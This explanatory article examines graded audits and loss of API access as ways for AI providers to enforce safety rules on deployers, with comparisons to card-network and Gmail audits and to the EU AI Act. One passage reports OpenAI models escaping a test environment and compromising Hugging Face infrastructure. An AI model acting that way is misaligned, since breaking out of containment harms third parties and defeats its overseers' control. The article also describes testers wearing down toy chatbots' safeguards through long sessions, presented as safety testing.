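# Graded audits and loss of access as means of enforcing safety standards on businesses that build on AI models

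## What providers require of businesses that build on their models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell the use of them to other businesses, which build them into products such as homework tutors, tools that rank job applicants, and chatbots on bank websites. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, the *deployer* is the business that builds on the model, and the *end user* is the person who uses the deployer's product or is affected by it. Providers attach safety rules to the sale in a contractual document that most of them call a usage policy. But a provider rarely sees a deployer's offices, staff or software, so it needs another way to learn whether the deployer follows the rules, and a way to respond when it does not.

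One approach combines audits with sanctions. A *conformance audit* checks whether a deployer's product and procedures meet a stated standard. An *audit tier* is a level of scrutiny, from a self-assessment form to an inspection by an independent firm. A deployer's tier depends on its product's risk and its past violations. The sanctions begin with a warning and escalate to *suspension*, a loss of access that the provider can reverse, usually once the deployer has corrected the fault. The last sanction is *removal of access*, which ends the deployer's right to use the provider's models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that contain parts of such a scheme, but neither sorts deployers into audit tiers.

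### The path of a request

When a pupil types a question into a maths tutor that a company sells to schools, the app passes it to the company's server. The server adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the deployer writes and the pupil normally never sees. These might tell the model to explain the method before giving the answer, stay on mathematics and use simple words. The server sends the question and the system prompt to the provider through the *API*, the interface through which a deployer's software sends requests to the model and receives answers. The model stays on servers that the provider or a cloud company runs. Each request carries a secret key, which the API uses to authenticate the sender, according to OpenAI's *Production best practices*. The key identifies the deployer's account, not the pupil. The provider may screen both the request, before the model answers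 it, and the answer. The answer then returns to the deployer's server, which can filter it again before the pupil sees it.

The provider has the text sent to the model, the text the model returns, the account and the volume of traffic. It doesn't see the age check at sign-up, the filter that the business applies to the model's replies, or the work of any teacher assigned to read worrying conversations. Many of the duties that providers impose concern these steps.

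Deployers often reach a model through another company, either a reseller or a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, which offers several providers' models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers customers who come by either route, and it forbids anyone to resell or relay access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through unauthorised channels. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which take effect on 20 November 2026, go further by requiring a business to obtain OpenAI's review and approval before its service lets third parties reach OpenAI's models directly. An ordinary application that uses a model only for its own features needs no such approval. The distinction matters for enforcement because an intermediary's account may carry the traffic of many deployers, and a provider that cannot tell them apart cannot audit or suspend a particular one.

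What a provider can audit also depends on how long it keeps the traffic. In March 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* that it would keep API data for 30 days by default, with stricter options for customers who needed them. Under the strictest, *zero data retention*, the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers after processing them. It can still screen the traffic as it passes, but it cannot go back and read past conversations. The maths tutor may need this arrangement. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* tells deployers not to process the personal data of children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent, unless they have zero data retention in place. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it leaves OpenAI without a record of the conversations it would most want to read if it audited a product for young children. It would have to rely on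 whatever logs the deployer keeps.

### Anthropic's three categories

The current version of Anthropic's policy has an effective date of 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms and tracks changes. It replaces a version that Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced for September 2025. Anthropic divides its rules into three categories, which place quite different requirements on a deployer.

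The Universal Usage Standards apply to everyone, from a person chatting in Anthropic's own app to a bank. They prohibit, among other things, weapons development, malware, the sexual exploitation of children, election disinformation and covert tracking of individuals. A few protect the enforcement system by barring customers from opening a new account to get around a ban or giving access to someone Anthropic has already banned. Anthropic adds that the rules restrict particular uses and do not exclude any industry as such.

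The High-risk Use Case Requirements apply where a model's output can affect a person's health, legal rights, money, job, housing or education. Anthropic permits these uses if the deployer meets two conditions. The policy applies both conditions to eleven areas of "High-risk AI Recommendation", including medical diagnosis, personal investment advice, credit, insurance, tenancy, hiring, university admission and immigration status.

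A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation and have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence where the law requires one for the activity. The review must take place before the advice reaches an individual who might rely on it, or before anyone acts on the decision, and the reviewer remains responsible for the result. The deployer must also tell the person concerned that AI helped to produce the advice or decision, though it need not name Claude or Anthropic.

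If a landlord's software uses Claude to rank rental applications, a qualified person must review the ranking before the landlord acts on it, and the applicants must be told that AI was involved. Neither requirement applies if the software only checks income against a fixed threshold and the model makes no judgment about the individual. Nor do they apply to general information, to internal drafting and research that does not itself become the advice, or to carrying out a decision that a person has already made. Where the law allows, Anthropic waives the human review for four kinds of wholly favourable decision: paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval does not count as wholly favourable. Approving a tenant or a loan is not on the list, so it still requires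 human review.

Separate conditions apply when a model's output controls hardware that could injure someone, without a person approving each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. Limits on speed, force, dose and the like must be built into the equipment or into a controller that works independently of the model.

The word "meaningfully" makes these rules difficult to enforce. Anthropic specifies the reviewer's competence and authority, but not how long a review should take, how many cases one person may handle or what record should remain afterwards. A clerk who approves four hundred rankings an hour may have full formal authority to overrule the model. The provider couldn't distinguish that clerk from a careful one using API traffic, which includes the model's recommendation but not what happens to it next. A conformance audit would therefore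 need to cover the reviewers' names and qualifications, the time they spent and the share of recommendations they changed.

The last category, Additional Use Case Guidelines, sets rules for particular kinds of product. A consumer chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. A deployer that builds an *agent*, meaning a system that acts through tools such as a browser, is responsible for what the agent does. Separate policies cover software in Anthropic's directories and products for minors.

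Anthropic covers the penalties for deployers that break the rules in one sentence. If it suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. Throttling slows the rate at which an account can send requests, and limiting presumably narrows what the account can do or how much, though Anthropic defines neither term. The warning is new. ConductAtlas records that the earlier wording provided for throttling, suspension and termination without a warning step. The five measures appear to escalate, but Anthropic does not commit to applying them in order. Nor does it state which violation earns which response, or how many warnings precede a suspension. Anthropic can therefore cut off a dangerous customer at once, on suspicion alone, but a deployer has little idea what the penalty for a first offence would be.

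### Products for children

Anthropic's rules for minors come closest to a working audit clause. The company does not allow under-18s to use its own consumer products, but in May 2024 it began to let organisations build its models into products for minors, on condition that they supply the safeguards. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), which announced the change, gives tutoring and test preparation as examples of the benefit. The same update introduced the high-risk requirements.

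Anthropic's guidelines for organisations serving minors list age verification, content filtering, monitoring and reporting, and educational material on safe use as possible safeguards. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which deployers should use alongside their own safeguards, not in place of them. Deployers must tell users that they are talking to an AI and should state publicly that they comply with child-protection law such as the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

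Anthropic commits to auditing these organisations periodically. If a deployer has a high violation rate and has not put the safeguards in place, Anthropic may ask it to do so. If the deployer does not, or if the high violation rate continues, Anthropic may suspend or terminate its account.

This is a small graded procedure, with a check, a chance to correct problems and, finally, loss of access. Anthropic does not specify who carries out the audits, how often, or what evidence a deployer must produce, and it does not define the violation rate. The rate is presumably the share of a deployer's traffic that Anthropic's monitoring flags. If so, it depends on the children's behaviour as well as the quality of the safeguards, since a tutor used by fourteen-year-olds will attract more forbidden questions than one for adult learners. Because a continued high rate is itself a ground for suspension,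 a deployer could do everything Anthropic asked and still lose access. The guidelines are also worded mostly as recommendations, using "should", although the Usage Policy makes compliance with them obligatory.

### How OpenAI's and Google's rules compare

OpenAI's guidance for products serving minors covers much the same ground, but OpenAI only reserves the right to audit, whereas Anthropic promises to do so. OpenAI's commitment to checking compliance is therefore weaker. Its guidance also puts the burden of proof on deployers, since customers who "fail to demonstrate compliance" may face sanctions. They may receive warnings, and repeated or serious non-compliance may lead to suspension or termination, so OpenAI can skip the warning in serious cases. OpenAI describes escalation more clearly than Anthropic does, because it ties the heavier sanctions to repeated or serious non-compliance.

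OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules for high-stakes uses but word them differently. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in a dozen sensitive areas, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and migration. It also forbids tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". Anthropic specifies when the review must happen and what the reviewer can do. OpenAI leaves both open to interpretation, which makes its rule easier for deployers to comply with but harder for auditors to apply. The two companies differ more on law enforcement. Anthropic prohibits using its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, though it may agree tailored restrictions with certain government customers. OpenAI allows law-enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved. OpenAI also states in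 its policy that customers can appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

The comparison for Google depends on *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), which collected the policies of 30 AI model developers as they stood in April 2024. Google had a single Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy for all its models. Like Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, it restricted medical, legal and financial advice and the tracking of people without their consent, but unlike theirs, it did not explicitly ban political campaigning. Google had disclosed that it had never taken an enforcement action under the policy.

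### From approving products to watching traffic

OpenAI once required every application built on its API to pass what it called a production review before launch. The API opened in June 2020 with GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how the deployer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI could cut off a deployer's access for "insufficient guardrails" alone, before any harm had occurred. The reviewers mostly judged a deployer's own account of its product. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, describes a form that asked for contact details, a LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration, the use case and plans for growth. In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer asked how much technical detail to supply, and someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied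 that a high-level summary should be enough.

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were running on GPT‑3 and tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for access that November but kept the review. According to its changelog, it then removed the review in two steps. From 25 October 2022, deployers could launch as soon as they had submitted the form, though OpenAI still asked for a screen recording of under two minutes and required the application to send an identifier for each end user. From 9 November 2022, deployers no longer had to register at all.

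OpenAI explained its decision in a notice that a developer quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The company believed that a mix of automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse better and cause developers less friction at the start. A spokesperson later added that the overwhelming majority of applications had passed the review anyway. Perhaps nearly all deployers were responsible, or perhaps a form and a short video could not show which ones were not. OpenAI's experience gives some support to the second explanation. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not foreseen or had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and the roleplay of racist fantasies. Before launch, reviewers can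 ask only about the kinds of misuse they have thought of. Monitoring catches more of the unforeseen kinds, but it covers only traffic.

Providers still require prior review where applicants are few or the stakes are high, but an ordinary deployer with an API key does not go through it. OpenAI now reviews model-access intermediaries and national-security customers in advance. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025) reported that OpenAI also reviews developers' apps before publishing them inside ChatGPT. Anthropic runs verification programmes for customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences who want it to adjust the safeguards on its models.

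With approval gone, providers rely mainly on their usage policies, which Klyman found varied enormously. He read all 30 and listed 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's and that of the Canadian company Cohere 46 each, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi only 6. Every policy banned illegal content, and 26 banned misinformation, but only 8 restricted medical advice. A deployer could therefore escape a rule by changing provider. The variation also burdens cloud companies. Amazon Web Services distributed models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 per cent of the 127 categories, counting as agreement any category that both policies included or both left out. A cloud company that enforced every policy would need a separate system for each, and Klyman saw little evidence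 that any had built one.

He was generally sceptical about enforcement. Developers published little about how they responded to violations, and a firm can easily publish a policy for appearances and never enforce it. But he thought the policies probably restrain businesses more than individuals, because companies worry about legal risk and have lawyers who read contracts.

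## The case for audits and sanctions run by the provider

Klyman doubted that providers enforce the rules they write. Advocates of provider enforcement mostly share his doubts about past enforcement, but they conclude that providers should do more because nobody else is so well placed to do it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made this case early, in *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* (February 2024). It observed that providers ran content filters on their own chatbots that users could not switch off, but required almost nothing of the businesses that reached the same models through the API. It added that filters which catch bad text still miss bad uses. For example, a deployer that hides from its customers that they are talking to an AI breaks the provider's rules even if none of the text is objectionable.

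### Why the provider

A regulator usually hears of an unsafe product from a parent or a newspaper. The provider handles every request the product makes to its model, so it can look for problems before anyone complains. It can also compare one AI tutor's traffic with that of dozens of similar tutors, which no school could do.

The provider's authority comes from its contract with the deployer. The provider can therefore demand a company's records without the statute a public inspector would need, which takes years to pass. A deployer that dislikes the terms can buy from another provider. The contract can require logs, test accounts and interviews with staff, and it can put the burden of proof on the deployer, as OpenAI's guidance on minors already does.

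The provider does not necessarily have a contract with every deployer, though. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny is a Chinese toy whose sellers have marketed it as using OpenAI's technology. According to Harding (2025), in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo. The marketing may have been false, or Alilo may have bought its access through another company. In the second case, OpenAI's contract is with the intermediary, and OpenAI can hold Alilo to its rules only if that contract requires the intermediary to identify its customers and pass the rules on to them.

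The provider's speed and reach also matter most for products like the bunny. An American agency cannot easily inspect a toymaker in China, but a provider can stop answering the toymaker's requests within hours, wherever the company is. OpenAI said it had done this to the maker of an AI teddy bear in November 2025, according to Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Retailers have shown that private gatekeepers can act quickly. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings after a consumer group sent them its test results. Amazon has since announced that AI toys on its site will need prior approval, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand*. But a retailer can only stop new sales, while the provider can also stop toys already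 in children's bedrooms from replying, because each reply comes from its model.

The last argument is that a company that earns money from every request can reasonably be asked to pay for some supervision. The Center for American Progress expected most of providers' growth and profit to come from API customers. It also thought neglect could be expensive, citing Facebook's fine of nearly $5 billion, which was due in part to abuses by outside businesses that used its platform. But providers also have a financial reason to ignore violations, since every suspension loses them a customer. The Center wanted the government to act too, with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, studying what providers required of deployers and Congress settling who is liable for harm.

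### How little providers asked

Six months later the Center again reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) reports that none of the six had made the changes the Center recommended. The review covered published rules, and the companies' enforcement teams may have been doing more than those rules showed. The Center now pressed for four measures.

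The Center wanted end users to be able to report a bad answer to the provider as well as the deployer. Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, ran on an OpenAI model, but users who reported a problem inside the app reached only Snapchat. OpenAI did not require deployers to forward such reports, and a deployer that has broken the rules has no reason to volunteer them. The Center also wanted safety filters switched on by default. All six companies offered filters, but only Microsoft reviewed requests to weaken its abuse monitoring. Microsoft asked applicants about their organisation, size and industry, and considered only seven narrow uses. The Center's other two demands were published figures on violations and on the action taken against deployers, and better instructions. It thought the safety rules belonged in the quick-start guides, because a business about to launch a product does not read through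 half a dozen overlapping policies.

In March 2026 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested what providers ask of a new customer. PIRG complained in *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (2026) that AI companies keep children off their own chatbots but let other businesses put the same models into toys, with almost no vetting of those businesses. Its staff applied for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* (da Costa, 2026) reports that they gave the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc."

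Landymore reported that four of the five companies asked only for basic details, such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the applicant meant to build and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated a talking teddy bear, each in less than fifteen minutes.

PIRG's test was small and covered only how developers get access. PIRG put no toy on sale and generated no traffic from real children, so the test does not show whether monitoring would have caught the bear later. In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to such later controls, telling PIRG that the company has strict policies, runs classifiers (programs that flag suspect text) and acts against developers who break the rules. But monitoring leaves the main problem for graded audits unsolved, because a provider that never asks who a product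 is for cannot assign it to a tier. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, told Landymore that in the companies' place she would at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children.

PIRG also searched online and found more than two dozen toys advertised as using leading AI models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. At least five named Google's Gemini, which Google forbids developers to use in products for minors. Advertisements are poor evidence of which model a toy uses, but either Google has customers who are breaking its rules or toymakers are falsely claiming to use Gemini. A register of approved children's products would let parents and retailers tell which.

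### How card companies police shops

The payment card industry has run a graded scheme of this kind for about two decades. A shop that takes cards may handle the card numbers on its own computers, where a thief can copy them and spend the customers' money. In 2006, Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain a common security standard for every business that handles card data. The card companies enforce the standard themselves.

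Card networks enforce their standards on shops through banks. A shop normally has a contract with the bank that processes its card payments, not with Visa, and that bank answers to Visa for the shop's conduct.

Visa sorts shops into four levels, mainly by the number of Visa payments they take in a year. Level 1 covers shops with more than six million, level 2 those with one to six million, and level 3 online shops with between 20,000 and one million. All other shops are in level 4. Each year, an outside assessor qualified by the Council, or an employee trained by it, examines a level 1 shop's systems, interviews staff and writes a report. Most smaller shops fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, which a company officer signs. Many shops must also have an approved firm scan their internet-facing systems for weaknesses every three months.

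The questionnaire depends on how the shop takes payment. A shop that sends its customers to a payment company's page never handles the card number and fills in a short form, while one that stores card numbers has to answer a few hundred questions. Shops can therefore reduce their paperwork by handling less card data, which is also what the card companies want.

After a theft of card data, Visa can move a shop to level 1 whatever its size, and the shop may have to pay for a forensic investigation. The card companies can also charge the shop's bank for the shop's failure to meet the standard, and the bank passes the charge on. People in the payments trade commonly put these charges at $5,000 to $100,000 a month, but the card companies publish no general schedule of charges. If the shop still does not comply, the bank can close its account, and the shop can no longer take cards. The bank may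 then enter the shop and its principal owners in a Mastercard database that banks check before accepting a new customer. An entry normally stays there for five years.

Some of this would carry over well to AI. The bank has a reason to know its customers because it pays when a shop fails, and a provider could put the same pressure on a reseller. The database tracks owners, so they cannot escape a shop's record by reopening it under a new name.

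The number of payments a business handles is a fair guide to how much a thief could steal, but the number of API requests is a poor guide to how much harm an AI product could do. A toy with five hundred owners may be more dangerous than a coding tool with a million users. Banks can also trace stolen cards by noticing that the victims of fraud have all used the same shop. Nothing similar alerts a provider when an AI tutor gives a lonely child bad advice. Providers also have less financial reason to act than card companies and their banks, which lose money directly to fraud. A provider loses little when a deployer's product harms a child, unless a court orders it to pay damages or press coverage hurts its business.

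### How Google checks apps that read users' mail

Google's scheme is closer to the AI case, because it controls access through an API. It covers apps that ask to read a person's Gmail messages or files in Google Drive. Google ranks the permissions an app can request by sensitivity, and permission to read mail is in the top group, called "restricted".

Google must verify an app before granting it restricted access. The developer has to prove control of the app's web domain, publish a privacy policy, explain why the app needs each permission and supply a video of the app using the data. For Gmail, Google accepts only certain kinds of app, such as mail programs and backup services, and bars them from using the data for advertising. Until Google verifies an app, users see a warning when they try to connect it, and only a hundred people can do so.

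Apps that pass restricted data through their own servers must also complete a security assessment at least once a year. When Google introduced the requirement in 2019, it told developers to expect to pay $15,000 to $75,000, or more in some cases. In 2022 it moved to a tiered version, the Cloud Application Security Assessment, in which an app's tier depends on factors such as how many users it has and what data it requests. Broadly, the original design relied on the developer's own checks in the lowest tier, an approved laboratory's review of the developer's evidence in the middle tier, and the laboratory's own tests of the app in the highest. An app that does not complete its assessment can lose its restricted permissions.

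The sanction appeals to an AI provider mainly because it is narrow. A developer that fails the assessment loses the right to read mail but can keep its account and its other permissions. An AI provider could make "products for minors" a similar permission, so that a company that failed its audit would have to stop serving children but could still sell to adults. The limit of a hundred users would also be useful, because PIRG could still have built its bear in fifteen minutes but could not have sold it widely before someone reviewed it. To enforce such a limit, a provider would need an identifier for each end user, which OpenAI required for a time in 2022.

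Google's assessors have an easier job than an AI auditor would. They check whether an app protects data, and security specialists largely agree on how to test for that. There is no comparable agreement on how to test whether an AI tutor is safe for a twelve-year-old.

### A scheme for a homework tutor

The following scheme illustrates how the parts might fit together. No provider runs it, and its thresholds and deadlines are invented.

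A company of twenty people sells a homework tutor to schools, and 50,000 children aged 10 to 15 use it. Pupils can type whatever they like, and the tutor remembers earlier sessions. The company filters the model's answers, and two employees read the flagged conversations. Some pupils are under 13, so the company has a zero-data-retention arrangement and keeps the conversation logs itself.

Every deployer starts in tier 1. It goes up a tier if its end users are minors, or if the model's output affects matters such as their health, credit or housing. It goes up another if people can type freely and the product has more than 10,000 users. The tutor meets both conditions, so it is in tier 3.

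| Tier | Example | What the provider requires | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A coding assistant for adults | Registration: the product, its users and their ages, any intermediary, and a named person responsible | At sign-up and after a major change |
| 2 | A tutor on trial with 300 pupils | Signed self-assessment with supporting evidence, and automated tests by the provider | Yearly |
| 3 | The tutor with 50,000 pupils | Remote audit by an independent firm: records, interviews and test accounts | Yearly, with automated tests every three months |
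| 4 | The same tutor after a serious violation | The tier 3 audit, a visit to the premises and unannounced tests | Every six months |

The company could move down to tier 2 by replacing the text box with menus of exercises. The Center for American Progress recommended restricting user input in this way because menus leave less room for abuse. The tutor would be worse but the audit would cost less, and the company could decide whether to make that trade.

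Cost is the reason for not auditing everyone at tier 3. If an audit cost what Google's early assessments did, the tutor would pay between 30 cents and $1.50 per pupil a year. A smaller tutor with 500 pupils would pay between $30 and $150 per pupil, and many that size would close. But if small products are spared this audit, an obscure and careless one can stay in a low tier until someone complains.

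#### What the auditor checks

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) provides most of a checklist. The Alliance, an industry body, wrote the guidelines for auditors of companies that use other firms' AI systems. Several of the controls apply directly to the tutor.

| What the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors look for | What the tutor's auditor would ask to see |
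|---|---|
| A yearly independent assessment, free of influence from the people who manage the AI | The audit contract, and proof that the auditor reports to the board |
| Version control and testing for prompts | Every system prompt used in the past year, with the test results and the name of the person who approved it |
| Collection and review of API logs | A sample of flagged conversations, with the time at which a member of staff opened each one |
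| Filters on what users enter, with regular attempts to defeat them | Records of attempts to draw the tutor into talk of sex, weapons or self-harm, and the changes that followed |
| Filters on what the model returns, tested in the same way | The answers that the filter blocked and a sample of those it let through |
| Secure storage of API keys | A list of the people and programs that can use the key |
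| A plan to correct each fault, and a record of any decision to put off a repair | Last year's findings, with dates and proof of repair |

At tier 2 the company would answer the same questions about itself and attach the documents. At tier 3 the auditor would pick the samples, question the two reviewers by video and use test accounts to pose as a pupil. At tier 4 the auditor would also watch the reviewers at work.

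Many of the guidelines require the auditor to confirm that a policy exists or that the company has defined a metric, but they set no pass mark, so a company with excellent paperwork and a poor filter could do well. The controls on audits and application security are also general, so the provider would have to add rules for children. The auditor would check how the tutor establishes a pupil's age, whether it tells pupils that it is an AI, and what the staff do when a child mentions suicide.

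The tests need to be long. PIRG tried seven AI toys for its 2026 toy-safety report, and two drifted into sexually explicit conversation under prolonged questioning. Cross told KERO that the Alilo bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the GoLabs AI Panda's after 30 to 40. The Panda also kept its memory of earlier conversations, so switching it off and on did not restore the safeguards. An auditor who put two hundred single questions to either toy could have passed it. The tutor's auditor should therefore run sessions of an hour or more and, because the tutor also has a memory, resume some of them the next day.

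Even a thorough audit can miss failures. Suppose the auditor runs 300 long sessions on forbidden subjects and the tutor handles all of them properly. By a standard statistical approximation, the true failure rate in such sessions could still be as high as 3 divided by 300, or 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If each pupil holds three sessions a week, the tutor handles 150,000. If one session in a thousand turns to a forbidden subject, that makes 150 a week, and a tutor that passed the audit could still mishandle one or two of them. The scheme therefore also requires a report button on the pupil's screen that sends each complaint to the provider as well as to the company, as the Center for American Progress proposed.

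#### What moves the tutor between tiers

A serious violation, false evidence, or a missed deadline for correcting a serious fault moves the tutor to tier 4. Two clean inspections in a row bring it back to tier 3.

A clean record does not move the company any lower, because children still use the product and it still has an open text box. After two clean audits, the interval between audits lengthens to two years. The company loses that longer interval if it makes a major change, such as adding a voice mode, and the auditor examines the new feature before most pupils receive it. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise wants audits after significant changes as well as at scheduled times.

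Curious pupils can raise an AI tutor's rate of flagged traffic, so a high rate leads to a check, not to the suspension that Anthropic's guidelines for minors allow. The provider compares the tutor with others for the same ages, and the auditor counts the harmful answers that reached pupils.

The rules for moving between tiers should also give the company a reason to report its own faults. If the company finds a fault itself, reports it within three days and repairs it on time, the fault does not affect its tier. If the company knew of the fault and the provider learns of it from a parent instead, the company moves up a tier.

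#### Deadlines and sanctions

The auditor grades each fault. The company has 24 hours to stop a fault that puts a child in immediate danger, if necessary by switching off the feature. It has 14 days to fix a serious fault, 30 for a moderate one and 90 for a minor one. It can ask once for more time if it explains in writing how it will protect pupils in the meantime.

Suppose the auditor finds that the answer filter stops working in sessions longer than half an hour. No pupil seems to have come to harm, so the fault is serious but not an emergency. The provider sends the company a *warning* that cites the rule, describes the evidence and sets a 14-day deadline. The company has five days to appeal the finding to someone who took no part in the audit. If the filter works when the auditor repeats the test on day 14, the provider takes no further action, but the finding stays on the company's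 record for two years.

If the filter still fails, the provider *limits* the account. It caps traffic at the current level, so the company cannot take on more pupils, and applies its own strictest filter to every answer. The company pays for the next test but does not pay a fine. A provider could write a fine into the contract, as the card companies do, but English and American courts may refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the interest it protects, and a fine would hurt small firms most.

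On day 30 the provider gives notice of *suspension*, which takes effect five school days later so that teachers can make other arrangements. Suspension applies only to the children's product. If the company also sells a tutor for university students, that tutor keeps running unless it has the same fault. *Removal of access* follows if the company has not repaired the filter after 90 days of suspension, is suspended again within two years, or has falsified evidence. The company then loses access for all its products. The scheme's advocates mostly assume that the prospect of these steps changes what companies do, but that is an empirical question.

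#### When the provider skips steps

The provider suspends the tutor immediately, without first issuing a warning, if it has credible evidence that pupils are receiving sexual content or encouragement to harm themselves, or that the company has deliberately switched off its safeguards. If the provider can isolate the dangerous feature, it suspends only that feature.

A classifier may flag a problem, but a member of the provider's staff decides whether to cut off access. The provider immediately tells the company the reason, has a second person review the decision within 24 hours, and gives a full ruling within five working days. If the decision was wrong, the provider restores access and clears the company's record. If a key is stolen, the provider takes the milder step of cancelling it and issuing a new one, and the theft counts against the company only if careless storage caused it.

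#### Terms of reinstatement

To apply for reinstatement, a suspended company submits a written account of what went wrong and evidence that it has fixed the problem. An independent firm repeats the tests that the tutor failed, including the long sessions. The tutor then serves 5,000 pupils for 30 days, and the other pupils regain access if nothing serious happens. The company spends the next year in tier 4.

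After removal, a company must wait twelve months before it can reapply, and it starts as a new applicant in tier 4. The provider never readmits a company that knowingly allowed the sexual exploitation of children. These terms apply to the owners and directors as well as the company's name, because PIRG's experience suggests that they could otherwise return the same day with a new email address and credit card. The terms still bind only one provider's customers, so unless providers share a list, as banks do through Mastercard's database, the company can sign up with a competitor on the day it loses access.

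## The case for enforcement by public authorities

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid had bought its systems from outside vendors and used them in hundreds of shops to identify suspected shoplifters. The Commission alleged that the chain had not taken reasonable steps to test the systems' accuracy, and that staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers. Rite Aid accepted the ban to settle the case. If a vendor had ended Rite Aid's access instead, the chain could have bought a similar system elsewhere. The Commission's order covered systems from every vendor, and no AI provider can impose such a ban.

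### What a public authority adds

A provider's auditor sees only what the deployer agrees to show. The deployer has a good reason to agree if it may lose access by refusing, but not if it expects to lose access anyway. Once the provider has cut off access, it can no longer put pressure on the deployer, so it may never learn what went wrong or whether the same people now run the product on another model. A public authority can demand records by law, and in many countries enter premises, whichever model the business uses.

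A regulator also earns nothing from the deployer, so it doesn't lose a customer when it finds a violation. Regulators have weaknesses, such as small budgets and political pressure, but they usually have to give reasons, hear the business's side and defend their decisions in court. A provider can promise the same in its contract, but it writes the contract and can usually change it.

Legislators can also set one standard for the whole market, so a deployer can no longer escape a rule by changing providers. Providers then have less reason to fear that they will lose customers to a laxer rival if their own policy is strict.

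Finally, if providers run the scheme, nobody inspects the providers. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the European Commission's AI Office and the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. No deployer was at fault. The model may also be the cause when an AI tutor gives a child dangerous advice, and the provider would then be judging a failure that was partly its own.

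### Who has which duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the words "provider" and "deployer" in an unfamiliar way. To Anthropic, a company that builds a homework tutor on Claude is a customer deploying its model. Under the Act, that company is the *provider* of an AI system, the school that uses the tutor is the *deployer*, and Anthropic is the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*.

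| Role under the Act | In the tutor's case | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic | Document the model and give businesses the information they need to build on it. For the most capable models, also test for and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| System provider | The tutor company | Make sure users know they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
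| System provider, if the system is high-risk | The tutor company | Manage risks, design the system for logging and human oversight, assess its conformity before sale and monitor it afterwards | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The school | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months | The same dates |

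The Act originally set the high-risk dates at August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, credit and parts of education. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys, but only if that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

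The tutor company's duties under the Act depend heavily on whether its product is "high-risk". A tutor that marks pupils' work so that the school can decide what they study next is high-risk, but one that only explains algebra probably isn't. The algebra tutor's maker would have to tell pupils that they were talking to an AI, but the high-risk rules would not require it to test its filters for talk of self-harm. Anthropic's guidelines for minors cover both tutors. The contract therefore requires more of the algebra tutor's maker than the Act does, although a regulator has much stronger means of enforcing the Act than Anthropic has of enforcing the contract.

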